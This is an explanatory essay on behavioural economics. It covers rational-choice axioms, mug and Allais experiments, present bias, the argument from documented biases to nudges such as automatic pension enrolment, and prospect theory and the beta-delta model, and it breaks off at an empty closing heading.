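# Behavioural economics and rational choice: do documented biases justify nudges?

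## The rational-choice model and the findings against it

Behavioural economics uses psychology to study economic decisions. It took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler collected cases in which people did not choose as economic theory implied they would. That theory, the rational-choice model, describes a person who has consistent preferences, holds coherent beliefs and picks the best option available.

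Some behavioural economists argued from these findings that if people predictably choose badly, governments and firms can arrange the setting of a choice so that people do better, without forbidding anything. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements nudges. Evidence about how people choose supports a recommendation about what governments and firms should do only if many other claims are also true. Both the evidence and the recommendation depend on what the rational-choice model assumed.

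### What the model assumes

In economics, a person's preferences are a ranking of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), economists generally suppose that this ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Economists call consistency conditions like these axioms. A rational chooser takes whichever available option ranks highest.

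These axioms don't restrict what people prefer. Somebody who would rather smoke than live to ninety can satisfy both. Earlier economists had assumed more. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons held that people choose so as to maximise their happiness. His twentieth-century successors assumed only that people rank their options. If the ranking also meets a technical condition called continuity, an economist can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Utility in this sense doesn't measure feeling, and for choices without risk it carries no information beyond the order.

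Risk calls for another axiom. Suppose a coin toss will settle what you receive. If it lands tails you get a book, whichever of two tickets you hold; if it lands heads, one ticket gets you a bicycle and the other a coat. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that you can ignore tails, since your choice of ticket makes no difference there, and should simply ask whether you prefer the bicycle or the coat. This is the independence axiom: a component that two gambles share has no bearing on which of them is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences satisfy axioms of this kind ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability and then summed:

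EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the person's utility. A cautious person can be consistent under this formula. Someone for whom a second $50 adds less utility than the first will take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

For choices spread over time, the usual assumption is that people discount the future at a constant rate. They multiply the utility of a reward by a factor δ, slightly below one, for each week they have to wait. With δ at 0.99, a reward a week away counts for 99 per cent of its full utility, and a reward two weeks away for about 98 per cent. An extra week of waiting therefore reduces the reward's discounted utility by the same proportion whether that week falls now or ten years from now.

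### From choice to welfare

Economists usually infer how people rank their options from what they buy, rather than asking them. If a shopper takes apples when pears are available at the same price, economists infer that she prefers apples and call this her revealed preference. The inference depends on an assumption about what the chooser believes, because a diner with a peanut allergy who orders a dish without knowing that it contains peanuts has not revealed a preference for eating them. Economists have tried to define preference by choice alone, without reference to the chooser's mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts those attempts as failures.

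Economists also use revealed preference to judge welfare. According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the standard practice is to assume that people's preferences are stable and do not depend on context, and to use the satisfaction of those preferences as the main measure of welfare. On this view, a person's choices show what she prefers, and therefore what makes her better off. An economist can value a new bridge by the tolls people would pay to cross it, without judging where they should travel.

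Inferring people's welfare from their choices requires those choices to be consistent. Suppose a woman picks A over B on one form and B over A on another, and the forms differ only in layout. Her choices then support two incompatible conclusions about her welfare, and the economist has no other evidence to decide between them.

### Why economists used it

Thaler has criticised the model throughout his career, but in an extract from his memoir in the Chicago Booth Review (2015) he credits it with giving economics its intellectual power. He argues that economics, unlike any other social science, has a single core theory from which nearly everything else follows. The theory has two premises: people choose the best they can afford, and prices in competitive markets move until supply equals demand. From these an economist can predict how a sugar tax will affect sales without first developing a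 psychological theory of sugar consumption. Thaler would keep the model as a starting point for more realistic ones, and he thinks that much of economic theory does not depend critically on everyone optimising. He objects when a conclusion does depend on it, as when an economist infers that everybody is already saving the right amount for retirement and so needs no help.

He also finds the model implausible as an account of how people think. A decent-sized grocery shop offers millions of combinations of goods within a family's budget, and no family compares them all.

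Milton Friedman had answered that kind of complaint in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* in 1953. Blackford's critique, *Economists Should Stop Defending Milton Friedman's Pseudo-science*, quotes the essay's best-known illustration. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles and could do lightning calculations. He may not know the mathematics, but someone who predicts his shots on that assumption will still do very well. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by how accurately it predicts what it is meant to cover, not by how realistic its assumptions are. A model meant to predict behaviour in this way, without describing the process behind it, is called an as-if model.

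Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage had already applied the idea to gambling and insurance. According to Starmer's *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004), they held in 1948 that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", whatever they may think they are doing. In 1952 they went further, arguing that the axioms are so appealing that hardly anyone would deliberately violate them, and that this is some evidence that people comply. Starmer objects that many people endorse principles they fail to follow, so the argument needs a further premise connecting what people endorse with what they do, which Friedman and Savage did not supply.

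The as-if defence is a serious one, but it has two limits. It justifies the model by its predictions, so it loses force when those predictions fail for the kind of choice the model is supposed to cover. It also supports conclusions about welfare less well than it supports forecasts. To conclude that a woman is better off with what she chose, an economist needs the preference to be hers in some fuller sense than acting as if she had it.

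### Mugs

Under the rational-choice model, a coffee mug is worth the same to you whether you are about to receive it or give it up, apart from its trivial effect on your wealth. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this in a series of experiments with students, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*.

In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and marked whether they would sell it at each price on a list from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and marked, for each price, whether they would rather have a mug or that much cash. Buyers marked whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

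At every price on the list, sellers and choosers both decide whether to go home with a mug or the money. In a later survey of the evidence, *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) call the two situations "objectively identical". Yet choosers gave figures close to those of the buyers, so people seem reluctant to give up the mug and hardly at all reluctant to give up cash. A second run with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, this time with price tags left on the mugs, produced medians of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

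The researchers first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens, to check whether they misunderstood the procedure or habitually asked high and offered low, as hagglers do. Each token had a fixed cash value to its holder, which the experimenters would pay on redemption. Over three rounds the students made 33 trades, exactly as many as theory implied. Then 22 of them received mugs. Since the mugs were assigned at random, about half of them, 11, should have passed to people who valued them more. In four rounds the students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The same people under nearly the same rules traded tokens freely but kept most of their mugs, which makes confusion and haggling poor explanations. The result also weakens one reply a follower of Friedman could make, that the anomaly is a product of questionnaires and would vanish in a market.

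The reply still has some support, though. Starmer cites later experiments in which repeated auctions of a particular design gradually narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The cause of the gap is also disputed. Kahneman and his co-authors attributed it to loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. As support, they cited an experiment in which Knetsch let students swap a mug for a chocolate bar or the reverse. Of those who started with a mug, 89 per cent preferred the mug, compared with 10 per cent of those who started with chocolate. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, ran further exchange experiments and concluded that such asymmetries do not support loss aversion.

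Each student in the three-group experiment gave valuations in only one role, so the inconsistency is between the groups, not within any student's answers. Because the researchers assigned students to roles at random, they can infer that a typical seller would have named a much lower figure as a chooser.

If we accept the inference, people have two valuations of the same mug. Infante and colleagues accept that having just received a mug is a poor reason to double one's valuation of it, and that in this sense the pattern looks irrational. But that does not settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, who ran the experiment, did not regard the gap as a mistake. They closed their 1990 paper by describing the endowment effect, their name for the extra value people put on what they already have, as a fundamental characteristic of preferences.

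### Savage's gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that poses a problem for expected utility theory. Savage discussed his own version the following year. In the first situation you choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and in the second between Gambles 3 and 4. The columns give the chance of each result.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
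| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people take Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. In the first situation, they are reluctant to give up a certain half a million for a gamble that might leave them with nothing. In the second, they will most likely get nothing anyway, and an 11 per cent chance feels much like a 10 per cent chance, so they choose the bigger prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports an early experiment on the Allais problem in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way.

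No assignment of utilities fits both choices. Write u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) for the utility of nothing, of half a million and of two and a half million dollars:

- Gamble 1 over Gamble 2: u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.89u(0.5) + 0.01u(0), hence **0.11u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0)**.
- Gamble 4 over Gamble 3: 0.10u(2.5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(0.5) + 0.89u(0), hence **0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(0.5)**.

The second conclusion is the first with the inequality sign reversed, so the two contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Caution therefore cannot make the choices consistent. The table shows why. Within each situation, the 89 per cent column is the same for both gambles, so by the independence axiom it should not affect the choice. Without that column, the two situations are identical.

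Savage had built his theory on a version of that axiom, and he reported that he too had picked Gambles 1 and 4 when he first met the problem. He then reduced the second problem, roughly as the covering hand does, to a choice between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the former and changed his second answer to Gamble 3. Starmer thinks the episode counts against the 1952 argument, because if even Savage could violate the axiom without noticing, its appeal is weak evidence that other people comply with it.

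Savage could have corrected his choices differently. Someone else could cover the same column, find that she preferred the chance of $2,500,000, and change her first answer to Gamble 2. Her choices would then fit expected utility as well as his. Allais saw no need to change either answer, since he did not accept independence as a requirement of reason. The two lines of algebra show that choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is inconsistent with the formula, but they don't show which choice to change or whether to reject the formula instead.

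### A plan that does not last

A man offered $100 today or $110 in a week may take the $100. If he is offered $100 in 52 weeks or $110 in 53, the same man may choose the $110, because he will be waiting a year anyway and one more week seems to matter little.

With constant-rate discounting, he cannot make both choices. The first implies u(100) > δu(110). The second implies δ⁵³u(110) > δ⁵²u(100), and dividing by δ⁵² gives δu(110) > u(100), which contradicts the first inequality.

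In week 52, the man again faces a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week. If he chooses as he did the first time, he takes the $100 and abandons his plan to wait for the $110. Economists call this present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight, which leads people to reverse earlier decisions.

These sums are only an illustration, and a researcher studying real people would have to rule out more ordinary explanations. The man might have an unexpected bill to pay in week 52. He might also distrust promises. If he thinks any postponed payment has a one-in-five chance of never arriving, $110 next week is worth only $88 to him on average, so he sensibly takes $100 now. He picks the larger of two payments a year away because both are equally doubtful. He has then made both of the original choices without giving the present any special weight.

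If neither explanation applies, constant-rate discounting still does not settle whether the man should keep to his plan and wait for the $110 or take the $100 in week 52. Someone who takes the $100 at every date discounts at a constant rate, and so does someone who always waits for the $110. One reason to favour the plan is that he made it calmly, with no money within reach. But he did not have to do any waiting the week he made it, as he does in week 52.

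### Describing, idealising, helping and steering

Questions about choice can be descriptive, normative or prescriptive, and the same formula often appears in answers to all three. Descriptive work studies how people choose, normative work studies how an ideal chooser would choose, and prescriptive work studies what would help real people, with limited time and attention, choose better. The finding that 17 of 29 subjects fell into the Allais pattern on Savage's gambles is descriptive. Whether an ideal chooser would obey independence is a normative question, and Savage and Allais disagreed about it. Advice to lay the gambles out in a table before deciding is prescriptive, and people can find it useful without knowing the axioms.

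Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that neoclassical economists use expected utility to explain, predict and prescribe choices under risk. Using the same model for description and prescription makes it easy to confuse the two. Evidence that people violate an axiom counts directly against the model as a description, but it does not count in the same way against the axiom as an ideal, because people can fall short of an ideal. The evidence also does not show that the ideal is a good one.

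A bias is a systematic departure of choice or judgement from a stated standard. In the mug experiment, the standard could be that a mug's value to a person should not depend on whether she has just received it. Sellers and choosers departed from this standard systematically, since the sellers' median valuation was higher. If individual valuations had varied but the two medians had been equal, the variation would have been noise rather than bias. This definition leaves open whether the gap is also an error.

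A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts behaviour without removing any of them or materially changing incentives. Sunstein and Thaler's stock example, which Infante and colleagues examine, is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director moves the fruit to the front of the counter and the cake to the back, keeping both on sale at the same prices. Removing the cake would be a ban and doubling its price would change incentives, so neither would be a nudge. Sunstein and Thaler call a person in the director's position a planner or choice architect. Her method depends on the kind of behaviour found in the experiments, because a customer with the fixed ranking of the rational-choice model would choose the same food wherever it was placed.

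## How the argument runs from bias to nudge

The cafeteria director can get her customers to eat more fruit, and Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argued in *Libertarian Paternalism* that she should. They made the case at greater length in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) and in their book *Nudge* (2008). They use "libertarian paternalism" to mean steering people towards what would make them better off while leaving them free to refuse. They move quickly from evidence that people choose badly to advice for those who design choices, so the claims in between are easy to overlook. Those claims are easier to see in a pension plan than in a cafeteria, because two researchers measured what happened when an employer changed its plan.

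### A pension plan changes its default

Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k), into which employees pay part of their salary. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied the plan at a large health-care and insurance company. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or telephone the plan's administrator. That month the company began enrolling new employees automatically. Unless they opted out or chose other terms, it put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment. Economists use the term "default" for an option that takes effect when a person does nothing.

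In June 1999, 86 per cent of the employees hired under the new system belonged to the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before it began. These figures, which Thaler and Sunstein quote, understate the change because the earlier recruits had had a year longer to sign up. When the earlier recruits had worked there for 3 to 15 months, as the new ones had by June 1999, only 37 per cent of them had joined. At that same length of service, 81 per cent of black employees hired under the new system belonged to the plan, compared with 22 per cent of those hired earlier. Among white employees, the shares were 88 and 43 per cent.

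Madrian and Shea give two explanations. Employees put off doing anything about their pensions, and many seem to have taken the default as advice from the company. Only the first looks much like a bias. A new employee who knows little about investing and assumes that the company picked a sensible option may be reasoning quite well.

### Six premises

Suppose another employer reads these results and decides to enrol her staff automatically, for their own good. Her argument needs at least six premises:

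1. People depart systematically from the rational-choice model.
2. These departures are errors by their own lights.
3. A planner can tell what they would choose without error.
4. A nudge moves those who err without much harm to the rest.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.
6. No other remedy is better.

Premise 1 is descriptive, and the pension study supports it, since the rational-choice model implies that a few minutes' paperwork should barely affect a decision about retirement. But a conclusion about what an employer ought to do also requires a premise about what people ought to do, a point philosophers trace to David Hume. The missing premise might be that planners should steer people towards whatever would make them better off by their own judgement, while leaving them an easy way to refuse.

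Some people reject that value premise. Sunstein (2013) begins *The Storrs Lectures* with John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for exercising power over him against his will. A follower of Mill can accept every finding in behavioural economics and still oppose a law that makes people save. Mill's principle applies less strongly to automatic enrolment, because anyone who dislikes it can opt out. Sunstein concludes that human error justifies some paternalism, usually in the form of nudges.

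The philosophers Hausman and Welch think that nudges raise a distinct problem because they can reduce people's control over their own evaluations. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver resents the law but has still made a choice from a limited set of options, while the man has lost some control over his own evaluations. To the extent that nudges reduce such control, they find them "alarmingly intrusive", however easy they are to refuse. Because an enrolment letter that explains how to opt out is very different from a subliminal message, their objection is weaker against this employer than against a planner who relies on people not noticing.

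Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge that they rely on a value judgement. They are mainly concerned with welfare, and they think it would be "fanatical" to let freedom of choice trump every other consideration in the cases they discuss. They also accept that evidence alone will not settle whether people do well to marry young, and that believers in autonomy will not agree that welfare overrides freedom of choice.

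### What the pension study supports

Premise 2 requires that many of the employees who stayed out of the plan made a mistake by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein infer this partly from the fact that most employees eventually join even when they have to sign up, and very few leave once an employer has enrolled them. On this view, the default mostly leads people to join sooner than they otherwise would.

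The low number of opt-outs is weak evidence that employees are content with the plan, however, because the inertia that keeps people out of a plan can also keep them in. At comparable lengths of service, 63 per cent of recruits were outside the plan under the old system and 14 per cent under the new. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about half of the company's recruits would have stayed with whichever default they were given. If staying put showed contentment, this half would have been content both in the plan and out of it. The default also seems to have done more than make people join sooner. Participation was higher among the automatically enrolled than among even the longest-serving employees hired under the old rules, so some of the new members might never have joined otherwise.

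Save More Tomorrow, a scheme Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, provides better evidence. Employees agree in advance to raise their contributions whenever they get a pay rise. At the first company to try it, those who joined increased their saving from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of their pay in a little over two years, and few dropped out. These employees had to sign up, which suggests that they already thought they were saving too little, but the results do not show how many of their colleagues thought the same.

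Premise 3 requires the employer to know whether her staff would save if they made no errors, and how much. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that most households could work this out for themselves, since the answer depends on future investment returns and on how long they will live. They also suggest that many employees have no settled preference about saving until they see the options. This helps to explain why defaults are so powerful, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend. If an employee has no preference independent of the default, there may be no error-free choice for her employer to discover. Whether people have such "purified" preferences is itself disputed.

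They suggest three substitutes for a planner who cannot assess welfare directly. She can select what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, require everyone to choose, or adopt the default with the fewest opt-outs. They admit that the first is circular if the majority's choice depends on the default. Counting opt-outs has the weakness already described. Requiring a choice avoids both problems, though some employees would rather not have to make one.

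Premise 4 concerns the people who were not making a mistake. Colin Camerer and his colleagues use the term "asymmetric paternalism" for policies that help people who err and do little harm to everyone else. The 3 per cent contribution rate at Madrian and Shea's company did not quite fit that description. About 65 per cent of the new recruits contributed exactly 3 per cent. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been about 53 per cent if automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. The difference, about 12 per cent of recruits, is apparently made up of people who would have joined anyway at another rate. Earlier recruits had most often picked 6 per cent, so many of these people were probably saving less than they would have without the nudge.

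The low default also complicates premise 5. Among employees in the plan, the average contribution fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. But so many more had joined that the average across all recruits, including those who contributed nothing, rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 per cent. Whether that was a gain depends on what people gave up, since somebody with a large credit-card debt might have done better to pay it off. Sunstein and Thaler thought it highly likely that the benefits of enrolment alone exceeded the costs, but they were less confident after considering the low contribution rate. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the published version of the pension study that total savings might even fall after a few years.

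Premise 6 needs a comparison with other policies. Madrian and Shea estimated that automatic enrolment would eventually raise company-wide participation by 25 percentage points. Earlier studies found increases of about 8 to 12 points where employers provided financial education. The default did far better on participation, but that is only a proxy for what the employer is supposed to care about. An employee who attends a seminar and decides to pay off her debts before enrolling counts as a failure in these statistics, though the seminar may have helped her.

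### Is paternalism unavoidable?

Another argument from Thaler and Sunstein seems to make some of this work unnecessary. The cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and any order will influence her customers. In the longer of the 2003 papers, Sunstein and Thaler consider four options: she could arrange the food to make her customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Hardly anybody would defend making customers obese, and a random order misses a chance to help them. If their choices depend on the order, the director has nothing independent to follow in giving them what they would choose on their own, although that option sounds respectful.

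*Nudge* retells the story with an imaginary director called Carolyn, who runs the food service for a city's schools. In an experiment, also imaginary, she finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 per cent. This version omits the option of making people obese, but Carolyn can instead maximise profits or favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes. Thaler and Sunstein again recommend that she do what is best for the children.

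Thaler and Sunstein concluded in 2003 that a form of paternalism cannot be avoided and that opposition to it is, in an important respect, "incoherent". That doesn't follow from the cafeteria example. In the same papers they define a policy as paternalistic if its purpose is to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. A director who puts the cake first because it is the most profitable item, or the soup first because it keeps the queue moving, influences her customers but is not a paternalist on this definition. She can therefore avoid paternalism even though she cannot avoid influencing what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein blur this difference in the 2003 papers by also using "paternalism" for any effect on people's choices. *Nudge* makes the narrower claim that it is impossible to avoid influencing people.

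The same is true of the pension plan. An employer must decide what happens to employees who return no form, but she could leave them out on the principle that nobody should take money from a person's wages without asking. Thaler and Sunstein might reply, perhaps rightly, that this principle leaves many people poorer in old age. But they would then be arguing that the paternalist reason is better than the alternative, rather than that the employer has no alternative, and for that they need the value premise and most of the other six.

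What remains of the argument still counters a common assumption among opponents of nudging, that the existing arrangement is neutral and only changing it would interfere with people. As Thaler and Sunstein point out, no law of nature sets pension contributions at zero when an employee does nothing. An employer who knows that her form keeps half her recruits out of the plan is partly responsible for that result, even if she inherited the form. Since she has to have some default, choosing a better one may burden her very little.

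None of this helps to justify nudges that a planner could do without, such as a warning label or a text message. Thaler and Sunstein themselves describe moving the desserts to a separate location as going "beyond the inevitable". A critic in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presenting paternalism as inevitable is itself framing, because people tend to accept a question as it is first put to them.

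### "As judged by themselves"

In the shorter 2003 paper, Thaler and Sunstein wanted planners to assess whether people are better off "as objectively as possible". In *Nudge*, their standard was that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". Premises 2 and 3 depend heavily on that phrase, which the economist Robert Sugden thinks has two meanings. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that *Nudge* is persuasive partly because it switches between them.

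On one reading, a person's own judgement is whatever she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. This reading applies to almost every choice, but since nobody meets those conditions, the planner has to work out the person's judgement for her. Sugden finds this reading in the book's discussion of obesity, where Thaler and Sunstein describe the health risks and infer that many people cannot be eating what is best for them, without identifying an error in those people's reasoning. Sugden gives the example of Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years. Bill might eat differently if he were better informed, but he believes his diet is sensible.

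The other reading counts only mistakes that people acknowledge. Thaler once noticed that his dinner guests were filling up on cashew nuts, so he took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. They could still have fetched the nuts, so this was a nudge, and they evidently wanted it. Sugden accepts that the phrase makes sense here. But he doubts that most of the choices Thaler and Sunstein want to improve are like this, since a person who lacks information, as Bill does, isn't aware of acting against his better judgement.

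Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many cases are straightforward. In one of his examples, Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her. In another, Ted wishes he could give up smoking, and graphic pictures on the packet help him to stop. Sunstein agrees that other cases are harder, such as that of Mary, whose employer enrols her by default in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover. She likes it, but she would have liked an expensive plan with better cover just as much if that had been the default. Her employer can use her judgement to rule out plans she would dislike, but not to choose between these two. Sunstein concludes that someone must assess her welfare more directly.

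In his response, Sugden accepted the straightforward cases but argued that the others remain difficult. He used another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses its benefits. Suppose that shortly before surgery Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks, and now wishes he had refused. Sugden argues that because Thomas's view of what makes him better off changes with the presentation, it cannot determine which presentation the doctor should use. This seems right, and Sunstein largely concedes it in his discussion of Mary.

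We cannot tell from the pension study how many of the company's recruits were like Edna and how many were like Mary, because both would have stayed in the plan. An employer could learn more by asking new staff, before enrolling them, whether they intend to join and how much they want to save.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 per cent said that they did. Sugden objects that a very small issue is enough for a yes, and that Sunstein began the question by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers let them lock themselves out of their accounts, and about 3,000 accounts a week were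 locked. Over a year, that could amount to nearly 6 per cent of customers if nobody did it twice. Neither figure is much evidence about saving or diet.

### Nudges that need fewer premises

A tax authority sends reminders to late payers because it wants the money for services that other people depend on. Its argument does not need premises 2 and 3, because it does not have to claim that late payers are making a mistake by their own standards, and some may be glad not to have paid. The authority still has to show that the reminders work, that they are worth the cost and that nothing else would be better. Mill's principle allows even compulsion to prevent harm to others, so it also allows reminders.

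Sunstein and Thaler call nudges that help vulnerable third parties "libertarian benevolence", and give organ donation as an example. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 per cent of participants agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. The result is strong evidence that defaults affect behaviour, but no evidence that they benefit the people who follow them. A government could also defend automatic pension enrolment as a way to spare future taxpayers the cost of supporting poor pensioners. It would then need evidence about that cost, not about anyone's biases.

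Some nudges that benefit the chooser don't depend on bias either. Sunstein points out that satellite navigation is useful to drivers who have no bias. He regards it as a mild form of paternalism that respects the driver's ends and improves only the means. Sugden replies that if all expert help that people voluntarily seek is paternalistic, the word no longer has a useful meaning. A driver who types in a destination is certainly in a different position from a new employee whose company starts saving on her behalf before she has said what she wants.

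### Three camps

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein divides participants in the debate into coercive paternalists, libertarian paternalists and antipaternalists. He treats these more as inclinations than as fixed doctrines. He is a libertarian paternalist himself, but he supports some mandates, such as compulsory seat belts.

Coercive paternalists include the philosopher Sarah Conly and the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes. They agree that people make serious mistakes and that others can identify those mistakes, but they reject premise 6 because they think mandates and bans often do more good than nudges. They question why people should be left free to make bad choices if the evidence shows that those choices ruin their lives.

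Sunstein counts the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the economist Mario Rizzo among the antipaternalists, who raise several objections. Some reject premise 2 and suggest that people who eat a lot of brownies may simply like them. Others doubt premise 3 because they doubt that officials know enough or have good enough motives. Those who believe that people have a right to make their own mistakes reject the value premise, and no experiment could refute them. Many prefer what they call boosts, which improve people's general ability to make decisions.

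For pensions, a coercive paternalist might require everyone to contribute, a libertarian paternalist would enrol everyone and let them leave, and an antipaternalist might teach people about saving and let them decide whether to join. All three can accept Madrian and Shea's figures. Sunstein reports that antipaternalists also criticise defaults for ignoring differences between people. The recruits who apparently ended up contributing 3 per cent, but would otherwise have chosen another rate, illustrate this concern.

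## Whether behavioural models are more realistic than the model they replaced

An employer who enrols her staff in a pension plan needs to know roughly how people depart from the rational-choice model, not just that they do. Behavioural economists have built models to predict this, but some critics think these are no more realistic than the rational-choice model. In *Law and Economics After Behavioral Economics*, Hayden and Ellis (2007) cite the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell, who argued that assuming perfect irrationality is as much a mistake as assuming perfect rationality.

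Mitchell's complaint applies more to loose talk about irrational people than to the formal models, which assume that people do a good deal of calculation. Two of the best known are prospect theory, for choices under risk, and the β-δ model, for choices over time.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version in 1992. It departs from expected utility in how it treats both outcomes and probabilities. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they already have, rather than by the total wealth it would leave them with. A common version of the value function is:

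v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The parameter α controls how quickly extra money loses its effect. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing $100 counts twice as much as gaining $100. Alexander Brown and colleagues pooled 607 published estimates of λ in 2024 and found an average of about 2.

Levine (2012), in *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?*, describes a coin flip that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails. With α at 1, λ at 2 and a weight of one half on each side of the coin, the bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45. Refusing is worth zero, so the person refuses, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

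Expected utility can also account for a refusal, but only by assuming extraordinary caution. A hundred dollars is a tiny part of anyone's lifetime wealth, so the utility curve would have to bend very sharply for losing it to matter. Levine uses a standard measure of caution, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For an American with lifetime wealth of $860,000, many people's choices between small laboratory gambles imply a coefficient of 27,950. Someone undecided between shares and government bonds has a coefficient of 8.84. No plausible utility function over wealth fits both figures, a problem economists call the Rabin paradox, after Matthew Rabin. Levine is a severe critic of behavioural economics, but he admits that he knows no way to explain the difference without letting attitudes to risk depend on context.

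Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. One widely used formula is:

w(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ and η both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, unlikely outcomes get more weight than their probability warrants and likely ones get less. The parameter η raises or lowers the whole curve.

Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper ran an experiment in Zurich in which one lottery offered a 95 per cent chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. Its average payout is 19 francs. Subjects stated the certain sum they would accept instead, called a certainty equivalent. The average answer was 15.16 francs, according to Einsiedler's *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026).

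Levine quotes estimates by Bruhin and his colleagues of 1.056 for α, 0.414 for γ and 0.846 for η. These give the 95 per cent chance a weight of 0.74, and the model predicts a certainty equivalent of 15.06 francs, very close to the real average. For a 5 per cent chance of the same prize, the weight is 0.20 and the predicted certainty equivalent is 4.36 francs, over four times the average payout. Expected utility theory cannot easily explain both attitudes. If utility is a power of the prize, someone cautious enough to accept 15.16 francs for the first lottery would accept almost nothing for the second.

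### The β, δ model

David Laibson applied the β, δ model to saving and consumption in 1997. Economists also call it quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It adds one parameter to constant-rate discounting:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities they get in later periods. As before, δ reduces a reward a little for each week of waiting. The new parameter β reduces all future rewards by the same proportion, however distant they are. If β is less than 1, the person has present bias.

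Levine reports an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, with the sums converted from Dutch florins. Offered $175 now or $192 in four weeks, 82 per cent of people took the $175. When the experimenters delayed both payments by 26 weeks, only 37 per cent did.

Suppose δ is 0.99 a week, β is 0.9 and utility is proportional to money. The choice now is between $175 and 0.9 × 0.99⁴ × 192, or about $166, so the person takes the $175. For the later dates, she compares 0.9 × 0.99²⁶ × 175, about $121, with 0.9 × 0.99³⁰ × 192, about $128, and plans to wait. Both later payments are multiplied by β, so β doesn't affect the plan. When week 26 arrives, the $175 is immediate and is no longer multiplied by β, so she again compares $175 with $166 and takes the $175 instead of waiting.

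### The old maximiser with new parameters

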